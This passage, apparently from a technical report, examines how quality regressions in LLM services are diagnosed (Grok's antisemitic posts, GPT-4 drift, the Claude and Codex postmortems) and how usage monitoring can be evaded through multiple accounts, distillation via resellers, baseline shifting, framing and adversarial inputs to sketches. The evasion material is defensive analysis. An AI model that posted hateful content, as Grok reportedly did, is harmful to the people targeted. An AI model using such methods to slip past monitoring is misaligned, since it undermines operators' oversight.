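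Several other changes happened around the same time. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the behaviour to a different line in the system prompt, an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. xAI had added it over the weekend and removed it on Tuesday, July 8. On July 9, Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, an update that PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* says he had planned before the incident. The posts stopped after the repair, but with so many changes in a few days, this is weak evidence of which one mattered.

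Ablations can separate the effects of such changes, and they are the best evidence in xAI's account. But xAI didn't give the rates of bad replies with and without each line, and its list of added instructions doesn't include the weekend line, so nobody outside the company can tell whether that line contributed.

xAI also said that no other service using its models was affected. This supports the claim that the fault lay outside the model, though only partly, because those services weren't reading threads on X. After the repair, staff simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies. That was a sensible check, but they had chosen those threads because they went wrong, and some would probably have gone right on a second attempt even without the repair.

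Musk suggested that users had manipulated Grok, a claim the historian Angus Johnston called "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist, antisemitic posts*. Before xAI published its account, Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a likelier cause than the line added to Grok's prompt that weekend. His view and xAI's may be partly compatible, because a new line in a prompt can trigger a sudden change while training determines how badly the model reacts to it.

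### Checking a service from outside

Customers and researchers have no logs, but they can send the same questions to a service on different dates or to different versions of it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this way. One of its first results, which became famous, was that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

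All 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. AI as Normal Technology's critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tried 500 numbers that weren't prime. The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it wasn't. It argues that the model had changed its default answer and that neither version could really do the task.

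Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called almost 99% of the numbers composite, so it scored close to 50%. The March version would also have scored 50% if it had answered "prime" every time, but it scored 84.0%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of numbers. The critics left out numbers with factors below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues included even numbers and multiples of 5, which the March version could recognise as composite.

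They also asked the questions with and without an instruction to reason step by step, which makes another two-by-two comparison.

| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell by 8.6 points without the instruction and by 32.9 points with it, so most of the larger fall came from how the model responded to the instruction. The average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, so the June version was evidently skipping the reasoning. These results are good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but much weaker evidence that it had lost an ability.

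The critics had a similar objection to the programming test. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it would run exactly as the model wrote it, and the June version tended to add text around the code, which made it fail. The critics complained that the study hadn't checked whether the code itself was correct. According to the later version of the paper, the code also had to pass unit tests, but correct code could still fail if the answer had extra text. The critics did accept that such changes matter to customers, because a program that runs the model's output directly will break even if the code itself is correct.

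OpenAI had labelled its two versions by date. Often a customer can't even be sure which model is answering, especially when buying access through a reseller, who might save money by substituting a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a comparison of two samples, one of answers from a trusted copy of the model and one of answers from the API. It measures the distance between them with the maximum mean discrepancy:

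MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the API, k measures how similar two answers are, and E stands for the average. For one-word answers, k could be 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the trusted copy answers "yes" 80% of the time and the API 60% of the time, the MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. If the rates were equal, it would be zero. To judge whether 0.08 could be chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and counts how often the shuffled samples differ by at least that much.

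*DiFR* (2025) describes another test, which ranks each API answer among about 100 answers from the trusted copy. If the API and the trusted copy use the same model, every rank is equally likely.

The MMD test often misses subtle substitutions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined quantised models, which store their weights less precisely to save money. For smaller models, the chance of detecting the substitution stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the test's false alarm rate. Reputable providers serving the right model can also fail the test because their software differs.

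Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that tolerates these legitimate differences. It stayed within their limit on false alarms for all 26 honest services they tried, and it detected substitution of 10% of requests with a few hundred queries, costing cents in API charges. The test would still miss much rarer faults. Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests at first, or two or three in a sample of 300. Because the routing was sticky, a single tester might have seen no misrouted requests, or almost only misrouted ones.

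*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what fraction of requests a reseller diverts, using prompts that ask the model to generate something at random. A small pilot shows how many queries the audit will need. A reseller can also switch models partway through a conversation and leave the original model's text in the history to disguise the switch. *Contagious Fingerprints* reports that testers detected 81% of such switches for closed models and at least 90% for models run locally when they gave the official model the same history for comparison.

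*KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of what a model knows, where different models tend to fail on different facts. It stores the official model's answers and later counts how many the suspect service matches. If the official model would match at least 90 of 100 answers on average, and the questions are independent, it has less than a 1 in 70,000 chance of matching 75 or fewer. The test is meant to be unaffected by changes to the system prompt, sampling settings and serving software. A customer whose provider passes can therefore be fairly confident that the model is the same, but its behaviour may still have changed for one of those reasons, as it did when Anthropic limited the length of Claude Code's answers.

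## Investigations in which several causes overlapped

An investigator who finds one real cause is tempted to stop looking for others. Suppose three unrelated faults have each added 0.2 percentage points to a failure rate, raising it from 1.0% to 1.6%. She removes one, and the rate falls to 1.4%. With 10,000 responses in each window and the clustering assumed earlier, the standard error of that fall is about 0.29 points, so she can't tell whether the rate has really changed. She may wrongly conclude that the fault she removed was harmless and restore it. If the faults start and end on different dates, one may begin just as another ends, and the failure rate will stay high despite the repair.

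Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of three investigations in which users' complaints had more than one cause. The companies were investigating their own products, and outsiders can't check most of the figures.

### Three server faults at Anthropic

Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, and Anthropic began investigating late that month. It found the three faults described earlier: the misrouting of short requests, the corruption that put Thai characters into English answers, and the compiler fault that interfered with how the model chose tokens.

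| Fault | Began | Models affected | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | From September 4 |
| Output corruption | August 25 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28, Sonnet 4 until September 2 | September 2 |
| Compiler fault | August 26 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) |

In the last days of August, a Sonnet 4 user on Anthropic's own API may have encountered all three faults. A Haiku 3.5 user could have encountered only the compiler fault, and an Opus 4.1 user on Amazon's Bedrock would have encountered none. Misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour on August 31, but it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Accurate reports from different users could therefore contradict one another. Anthropic said that the reports looked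 like random, inconsistent degradation and didn't point to any single cause.

Anthropic found the causes one after another. In its first notice, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, it attributed 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 to a rollout of the software that runs the models, and said it had reversed the rollout. The dates match those of the output corruption, which affected Sonnet 4 for another five days. On September 9, in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, the company declared two faults resolved. It kept investigating, partly because people were still complaining about Opus 4.1. Three days later it added that the second fault had also affected Opus 3.

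Even the compiler fault is hard to attribute to a single cause. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the model sometimes dropped its most probable token at temperature 0. Two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could give different results for which token was most probable, so the engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding a fault in the shortcut for finding probable tokens. Neither the faulty shortcut nor the removal of the workaround would have caused visible harm alone.

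The fault was also hard to study because it came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers eventually wrote a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on Google's TPU chips. They never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as well. The reversal was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show whether the compiler fault contributed to the complaints about Sonnet 4.

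The company's privacy controls also slowed the work. They especially limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the conversations engineers could read were unlikely to be typical. A user who sees a Thai word in an English answer will probably report it, but one who gets slightly worse code from a misrouted request may not notice.

### How 0.8% of requests can reach 30% of users

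About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, although misrouting affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests for most of August. If each request independently has a probability p of going wrong, a user who sends n requests has a probability of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

of meeting the fault at least once. With p at 0.008 and n at 45, this is 1 − 0.992⁴⁵, or 30%.

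Real requests were not independent, because of the sticky routing described earlier. The table shows how this affects a group of users who each send 45 requests, assuming that the requests in a session either all go right or all go wrong.

| Routing | Users with at least one misrouted request | Misrouted requests per affected user |
|---|---|---|
| Every request independent | 30% | 1.2 |
| Three sessions of 15 requests | 2.4% | 15 |
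| One session of 45 requests | 0.8% | 45 |

The share of misrouted requests is 0.8% in every row. Stickiness spares most users and gives a few of them a very bad day.

The fault reached 30% of Claude Code users partly because people start many sessions in a month. At an independent risk of 0.8% each, 45 sessions give a user the same 30% chance of meeting the fault as 45 separate requests. The risk also rose sharply after the load-balancing change of August 29. At 16%, two sessions give a user a 29% chance. Anthropic didn't say how much of the 30% came from the final week, but it could easily have been most of it.

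The operator can use the 30% figure to estimate how many people have reason to complain, but needs the share of requests to estimate the effect on the average answer. Reading "30% of users" as 30% of answers would greatly exaggerate the fault.

### Three product changes in Claude Code

The complaints of March and April 2026 also had three causes, but Anthropic traced them to changes in its coding tool and two related products rather than to the servers.

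| Change | Dates | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Those left on the default |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Those resumed after an hour idle |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | All those using the new prompt |

Only the first two causes overlapped, for less than two weeks. None of the three was active between April 10 and April 16, so a tester who tried then to reproduce the problems reported in March would have found nothing wrong. The word limits cannot explain any complaint from before April 16.

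Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting because Claude had sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much faster answers on most tasks. The company misjudged how much its users would mind the worse results.

The bug in resumed sessions came from an attempt to save money and time. Servers store the processed form of a recent conversation, a practice called prompt caching, to avoid processing it again for the next message. The stored copy was gone after an hour without messages, so Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning before reprocessing the conversation. The bug repeated this deletion on every later turn, so if a message arrived while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning about the current task.

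Each deletion also changed the conversation, so it no longer matched the stored copy and the servers had to process more of it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. If so, one bug caused two seemingly unrelated complaints, about forgetfulness and usage limits. A second change may also have increased usage. According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post on the affair, a user's log of 119,866 API calls showed that Claude Code had switched most of its caching from one hour to five minutes between March 6 and March 8. That was more than two weeks before the bug, so it is a more likely cause of any early complaints about limits.

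Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff. One, which changed how the servers queued messages, ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers didn't catch it even when they tested public versions. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. The engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later gave two Claude models the code to review, along with related code for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

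Several weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the word limits before the later ablations showed the 3% drop. Anthropic didn't say how many questions the relevant test contained. If it had 500 questions and a pass rate of 80%, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so a drop of 3 points on one test out of many could be luck. Luck is less likely because the drop appeared in two models. Withdrawing one instruction also had so little downside that the company hardly needed to be certain.

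Anthropic also said that the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. The 3% is therefore the effect of that line with the rest of the prompt in place, and the line might do less damage in a different prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* treats a user's successful workaround as further support for the diagnosis. But the workaround countered five kinds of behaviour at once, so we can't tell from its success which of them mattered.

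### An outside audit that blamed one change

Ben Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026) supported one group of complaints with an analysis, produced by Claude, of 6,852 Claude Code sessions from a single set of programming projects. Its main measure, the number of files the model read per edit, fell from 6.6 in the period up to February 12 to 2.0 in mid-March. The analysis linked the decline to a rollout in early March that hid the model's reasoning from users, and estimated that the reasoning had already become about two-thirds shorter before the rollout.

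Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, replied that the rollout affected only what users saw. He pointed to two other changes, the lower effort setting and adaptive thinking. Adaptive thinking, which Anthropic had introduced with Opus 4.6 on February 9, lets the model decide how long to reason.

The weekly figures fit the later postmortem's three causes poorly. Reads per edit dropped from 5.2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, about two weeks before the effort setting changed and more than five weeks before the bug in resumed sessions. Adaptive thinking fits the date better. According to *Thinking Depth Regression*, Cherny afterwards examined five sessions already set to high effort. He found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, while its answers were correct on the turns where it had reasoned at length. This is suggestive, but a handful of turns can't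 show how often the problem occurred. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking among the causes.

The work had also changed. Vanik reports running one to three sessions at a time in February, then five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. Monthly requests to the model rose about 80-fold, only partly because of wasted effort. The audit's percentages imply roughly 1,200 edits in the good period and 14,900 in the bad one. An agent exploring unfamiliar code reads more files per edit than one carrying out a finished plan, so a different mix of tasks could lower the ratio of reads to edits without any change in the model. The ratio had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first and second weeks of data, before any of the suspected changes.

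Another of the audit's measures has no usable baseline. A script that detected Claude trying to stop work too early fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so the earlier count may be zero only because the behaviour wasn't being recorded.

The audit is good evidence that something changed in these projects, but much weaker evidence for its single explanation. Replaying some of February's tasks at fixed settings would have helped to show how much of the decline came from the model and how much from the new workload.

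### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, began to complain around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on September 15, 2025. The company saw no sign of trouble in its own use of the tool or in its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written on behalf of the Codex team, describes how a group of engineers then spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one by one.

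OpenAI's engineers began by simplifying the system. Everyone at the company switched to the same setup as outside customers, and the engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn pieces of software on or off. Sixty independent switches allow 2⁶⁰ configurations, or about a billion billion, so nobody could have tested them all. But because the engineers removed so many flags at once, they wouldn't have known which one was responsible if the complaints had stopped.

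The team looked for possible causes by training models to predict hourly user retention, a measure of whether people keep using the product. The models used attributes of the requests, including the client version, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and type of subscription. If hardware improves the predictions even after the other attributes are included, it is worth investigating. This approach doesn't require anyone to judge the quality of an answer, which suits a service with millions of requests. But people also stop using a tool because they have finished work or found a competitor, so a pattern in who leaves can't establish the cause.

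The team therefore also ran coding tests on each type of hardware. Some older machines did slightly worse, a result the retention models partly supported, and OpenAI removed them. Tibo gives no figure for either effect, so the evidence against the older hardware is two weak findings that agree.

| Suspect | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Older hardware | Retention models and tests on each type | Slightly worse results |
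| Summarising long conversations | User feedback, then tests | Worse results with each summary |
| Sampling software | User reports of answers that switched language | Fault in under 0.25% of sessions |
| Two months of prompt changes | Tests | No contribution |
| Web search | Tests | No contribution |
| Two extra line breaks in each request | Comparison of the exact tokens sent over several months | No effect on performance |

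The sampling fault was a bug in software that restricts the model's next token so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and some answers switched to another language mid-sentence. Users of Claude had seen almost the same symptom two months earlier, for an unrelated reason. If the fault affected 0.25% of sessions, a person with 45 independent sessions would have about an 11% chance of encountering it.

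When a conversation nearly reaches the limit of the text that the model can take in, Codex asks the model for a summary and starts again from that, a process OpenAI calls compaction. The tests showed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session grew, and a rising share of sessions used them. Average quality could therefore decline without any new fault, simply because more sessions were being summarised. Users had also been connecting more outside tools to Codex, which OpenAI advises against for the best performance.

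Tibo concluded that a combination of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour, rather than one large problem, was responsible for the complaints. That may well be right, but the team didn't estimate how much each one contributed, so it couldn't show that together they were large enough to explain what users had noticed.

### A slowdown that the investigation missed

At least one fault remained, in a version of the Codex command-line program that OpenAI had released on October 1, 2025. A new security measure in that version deleted certain environment variables, which are settings that one program passes to the programs it starts. Some of these variables tell software where to find fast libraries for mathematics and graphics chips. On some computers, code that Codex ran could no longer find the libraries, so it used slow substitutes without giving an error message.

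In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the programmer John Zachary Fitch says he traced the problem to this measure and reported it on January 8, 2026. His basic test was to print the variables in an ordinary terminal and again inside Codex, where they were empty. OpenAI removed the measure within about a day. In Fitch's benchmark, a calculation that had taken 2.71 seconds then took 0.239, 11 times faster. Only Fitch reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work on graphics chips, but OpenAI confirmed slowdowns of more than tenfold in its release notes and thanked him for the investigation. In the note with its *fix*, OpenAI explains that it had added the measure as a precaution and not because of any known security problem.

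This was hard for the October investigation to find because the deletion happened before the program had started most of its logging, and didn't happen at all in the debug builds that developers use. It also affected only people who relied on those variables. Tibo's team tested every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, which introduced the slowdown, but the test tasks presumably didn't need the missing libraries. The team also checked OpenAI's servers for delays and found that the servers had become faster, but the slow step was on the user's own computer.

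The team had noticed Codex retrying some tasks with longer and longer time limits, and attributed this to having designed the model to be persistent. Slow libraries would encourage the same behaviour, though nobody has shown that they caused it in the sessions the team examined.

The fault Fitch found is better understood as one more item on the list from OpenAI's specialists. He presents it as the root cause they couldn't find, but the complaints had begun around mid-September, two weeks before the faulty version came out, and slow calculations don't explain answers that change language.

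### What reports, logs and tests contributed

In all three cases, users noticed the decline before the company's routine measurements revealed it. Their general impressions did little to help find the cause, since any of the changes to Claude Code could have made it feel less intelligent. Specific examples were much more useful. Codex users reported answers that switched language, and engineers matched these to the sampling bug. Anthropic learned that Opus 3 was affected from complaints that fitted the compiler fault.

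OpenAI made such reports more useful by changing its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it. Engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. Reports can't be used to calculate how often a fault occurs, though, because nobody knows how many people had the same problem without reporting it.

The companies could calculate rates from their records only after they knew what to count. Once Anthropic suspected the routing, it could calculate that 0.8% of requests had gone to the wrong servers. It gave no comparable figure for the compiler fault.

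Tests were poor at detecting problems but much better at checking causes that engineers already suspected, such as the old hardware and the word limits. After the 2025 incident, Anthropic developed tests that were better at distinguishing working servers from broken ones, and planned to run tests continuously on its live systems. These might not catch a fault in the program on the user's side, and seven months later the company's tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported.

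Customers can run their own tests, with similar limits. LiveNerf, an open-source tracker, asks Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 hard questions every day through Claude Code and uses a second model as a control. According to Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, LiveNerf showed no change up to October 23, 2026, the day before a post asking whether the model had become "dumber" attracted more than 900,000 views. One day's score on 78 questions has a standard error of up to 5.7 points, although repeating the same questions makes comparisons between days more precise. LiveNerf also fixes the effort level, so it would have missed the March 2026 change that started the trouble with Claude Code. Detecting that change would have required a second daily run with all settings at their defaults.

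## How hostile users defeat attribution

The methods described so far assume that each account belongs to a different person or organisation, that the baseline window shows normal behaviour, and that nobody picks requests to exploit the hash functions inside a sketch. These assumptions are reasonable for most customers, who have no reason to hide. A hostile user can break all of them, and each needs its own defence.

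### One actor behind many accounts

Suppose the service with five million accounts receives 100,000 extra requests in a day. They might all come from one account, or 10,000 accounts might each send 10 more than usual. The total rises by the same amount either way, but the k-ary sketch measures the accounts' changes by the square root of the sum of their squares. The single account produces a signal of 100,000, while the 10,000 accounts together produce √(10,000 × 10²) = 1,000. In general, dividing the same requests equally among m accounts divides the signal by √m.

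The individual accounts are even harder to find. The earlier example, with 32,768 counters in a row, had a standard error of up to 63 requests per account, so a rise of 10 is too small to distinguish from noise. Exact counts would help very little, because thousands of honest customers also send ten more requests than they did the day before. The change is no longer sparse, so there is no short list of accounts to recover.

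The remedy is to count by something that the accounts have in common.

| What the operator counts | Keys that changed | Extra requests per key | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, if one sent everything | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Accounts, if 10,000 shared the work | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Payment cards, with 500 of those accounts on each | 20 | 5,000 | 22,361 |
| Prompt templates, if they all used one | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

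The shared trait must also be uncommon among other customers. If the 10,000 accounts share only a country, and honest customers there send two million requests a day, an ordinary 5% swing in honest traffic is as large as the whole attack.

### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's answers. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers is called distillation, and companies routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account.

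| Company | Exchanges | Anthropic's stated evidence for naming it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic says it also relied on links between internet addresses and, in some cases, on other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

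Individual requests revealed little. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data. Anthropic became suspicious of such prompts because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Counting identical prompts would miss many of these variations, but clustering prompts by meaning could group them.

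The companies allegedly bought access through resellers, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Accounts therefore don't reliably identify an actor, because each actor's requests are spread across many accounts that other actors also use. Closing accounts didn't stop the traffic, because new ones replaced them.

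The evidence that accounts worked together is the easiest to accept. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic saw accounts with identical patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. But a reseller might pay for all its accounts together and spread any customer's requests among them, so these traits may identify the reseller rather than the laboratory using it.

The prompts are better evidence of the users' purpose. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would make useful training data. Others asked it to grade answers against set criteria, which could help train a model, although many businesses use Claude for grading too.

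Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three names, but the claim about who was responsible is the hardest to check because the company hasn't published the metadata. It reports that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release, but plenty of ordinary customers would do the same. Outside confirmation would be valuable because Anthropic competes with these companies and used the report to argue for limits on chip exports. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, presented the claims as accusations and placed them in a long-running debate over how to distinguish fraud from standard industry practice.

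### Innocent people in the group

Suppose 10,000 of the five million accounts are hostile, and a grouping rule catches 95% of them but also flags 0.5% of the other accounts. It flags 9,500 hostile accounts and about 24,950 innocent ones, so 72% of the flagged accounts are innocent.

Requiring a second trait with the same error rates would reduce the innocent accounts to about 125 if the two traits were independent, but often they aren't. Students in one class may share a university network and a payment method, and send nearly the same prompt on the evening before an assignment is due. Following chains of links can include more innocent accounts. If one account shares a card with a second, which shares a network with a third, a rule that follows every link will group all three, and a busy café's network could add hundreds of strangers.

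Wrongly grouped customers may lose access to a tool they need for work. Milder measures also burden honest users. Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters most often exploited those routes, so honest students and researchers now have to pass the stricter checks too.

An analyst can attribute a change to a group of accounts without closing any of them. She can recalculate the change, leaving out the suspected group, and see how much of it remains. If the change disappears, it came from that group. She can then look for stronger evidence about each account before anyone loses access.

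### A baseline that someone has shaped

A hostile user can also make a change look small by increasing traffic gradually, so that a moving baseline rises with it. Suppose an account sends 100 more requests each day than the day before, and the operator forecasts its traffic with the moving average described earlier, with α at 0.5. After a few days, the forecast lags behind the true count by a constant 100/0.5 = 200 requests, well below the alarm threshold of about 575 in the earlier example. After 100 days, the account sends 10,000 more requests a day than at the start and has never set off an alarm.

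Comparing today with a fixed window from 100 days ago would reveal the whole increase. A CUSUM chart would also catch it if the operator kept the baseline mean m fixed, because the excess would accumulate. If the operator recalculated m every week, the growth would become part of the baseline and drop out of the sum. However, a comparison with an old baseline also picks up changes in honest customers' habits over the 100 days, so it makes sense to keep both a recent and an older baseline, and to treat an alarm from the older one as a reason to look more closely.

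Planted traffic distorts the baseline more abruptly. If an account that normally sends 200 requests sends 9,000 meaningless ones in the baseline window and 10,000 real ones in the next, subtracting the baseline gives a rise of only 1,000. Using several earlier windows reduces the distortion, especially if the baseline is their median. If the account sent 200 requests in six of the last seven comparable windows and 9,000 in the other, the mean is 1,457 but the median is still 200. To raise the median, the user would have to plant traffic in at least four of the seven windows, which takes more requests and is easier to notice.

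The median is less convenient than the mean with sketches. An operator can average several tables counter by counter, but taking the median of each counter doesn't produce a sketch of the median counts. The analyst has to estimate each account's count in every window and then take the median, so she needs to know which accounts to check.

### Blaming someone else

The sender controls some traits of a request, so a hostile user can imitate another source. Suppose a client version sends 10,000 requests a week and the model refuses 200 of them. Someone then sends 3,000 requests under that version's name, and the model refuses them all. The version's recorded refusal rate rises from 2% to about 25% (3,200/13,000), and the operator may withdraw software that works properly.

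Replaying the 3,000 requests would rule out a software change as the cause, because the model would refuse them under any other version of the software too. But a replay can't show who sent them. To find that out, the investigator needs to consider who could have set each trait of a request. The sender writes the prompt and may choose the client name, whereas a payment record comes from someone else. Even a valid access key shows only which key was used, because someone may have stolen it.

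In the distillation case, a match with a senior employee's public profile is weaker evidence than a record that only the company could have produced, because anyone can copy details from the profile. Nothing in Anthropic's report suggests that anyone impersonated the three companies, and sending 13 million requests would be an expensive way to frame MiniMax. Framing DeepSeek with 150,000 requests would cost less, so that attribution depends more on the unpublished metadata.

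### Inputs that depend on the hash functions

A sketch's guarantee covers inputs fixed before its hash functions are chosen. With Count-Min's δ at 1%, for example, about one key in a hundred may have a poor estimate. A hostile user who finds out which keys those are can choose them deliberately.

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) explains the problem using a sketch that estimates the sum of squared changes, which the k-ary sketch uses to set its alarm threshold. Like Count-Sketch, it gives each key a random sign, but it adds up all the signed changes and squares the total. The table applies this to four keys with the signs +, −, −, +.

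| Changes in the four keys | Signed sum | Estimate | True sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| +1, −1, −1, +1 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

The estimate averages exactly 4 in both rows over all 16 ways to choose the signs. But someone who knows the signs can pick changes that make the estimate far too low or far too high.

An **adaptive adversary** chooses later inputs after seeing how the system answered earlier ones, and doesn't need access to the sketch to do so. In an example from Woodruff and Zhou, a network slows or reroutes traffic that its sketch flags as suspicious, and the attacker responds by spreading the traffic out. A language model service also reveals something about its sketch whenever it limits or closes an account based on the sketch's estimate.

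Inputs can come to depend on a sketch's results without any hostile intent. *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) mentions a grocery shop that uses a sketch to find its best-selling goods and then changes its stock, which affects what people buy next. The same would happen if an operator changed a system prompt because of a sketch's results and users then changed what they asked.

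Random samples have a similar weakness. An adversary who can see which items a sample keeps can steer it until it contains only the largest or smallest values, according to Woodruff and Zhou. An operator that clusters a sample of its conversations should therefore not reveal which ones it sampled.

### A limit on every linear sketch

If a linear sketch has fewer counters than keys, some patterns of change cancel out in every counter. Someone who knew such a pattern could send it without changing the sketch.

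Hardt and Woodruff proved that an adversary can learn enough about a linear sketch to make it fail, just by choosing inputs and seeing the answers. Their proof uses an easy task, in which the sketch must judge the size of a change, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sketch must answer 0 if the size is at most 1 and 1 if it is at least B, and either answer is acceptable in between. For any fixed B, however large, their method finds inputs on which the sketch gives the wrong answer with a constant probability.

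The method works on any linear sketch with up to about n − log(nB) counters, where n is the number of keys, so a safe sketch needs almost as many counters as an exact table. The number of queries the adversary needs grows polynomially with the number of counters and B. Because the attack is efficient, cryptographic techniques that resist only efficient attacks can't protect the sketch.

The result also applies to recovering changed keys, even when there is only one to find. For any fixed level of accuracy, the number of counters must grow in proportion to the number of keys. Some compact sketches work for every input at once, so an adversary gains nothing by learning how they are built. But their error can grow with the sum of the small changes, as in the earlier guarantee for sparse recovery. If one account changes by 1,000 and each of a million others by 1, such a sketch may report that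 nothing changed. A guarantee based on the square root of the sum of squares would rule that answer out, because it would allow an error of only about 1,000.

Hardt and Woodruff's adversary is more powerful than any customer. It can raise or lower the count of every key and gets an answer each time. A customer can only add requests from accounts he controls, shares the counters with everyone else, and may learn only that he has lost access. The theorem therefore doesn't show how quickly a real customer could defeat a sketch.

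### What attackers achieved in tests

In *Compact Frequency Estimators in Adversarial Environments*, Markelon, Filić and Shrimpton (2023) measured how far an adversary can distort the estimates of particular sketches, including Count-Min and HeavyKeeper. Count-Min never underestimates a count, so the adversary tried to make an absent key look frequent. HeavyKeeper, which is available in the Redis database, stores a fingerprint of one key and a count in each cell, and other keys mapped to that cell sometimes reduce the count. It almost never overestimates, so the adversary tried to hide a frequent key.

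The adversary could insert about a million items (2²⁰) and ask for the same number of estimates. The table gives the average error over 100 trials. All the sketches used about the same amount of memory. The third sketch, Count-Keeper, is the researchers' own design.

| Sketch | Error with public hash functions | Error with secret hash functions |
|---|---|---|
| Count-Min | 263,018 | 261,116 |
| HeavyKeeper | 1,047,503 | 1,038,805 |
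| Count-Keeper | 131,821 | 130,797 |

For inputs fixed in advance, a Count-Min sketch of this size would have an error of at most about 1,400 in 98% of cases. The adversary produced an error nearly 190 times that bound for a key that had never appeared. HeavyKeeper missed almost all of the roughly one million appearances of a frequent key.

The hidden key is the more serious problem for an investigator. If Count-Min wrongly flags an account, she can check the logs and find no such requests, but she has no reason to look for an account that HeavyKeeper misses.

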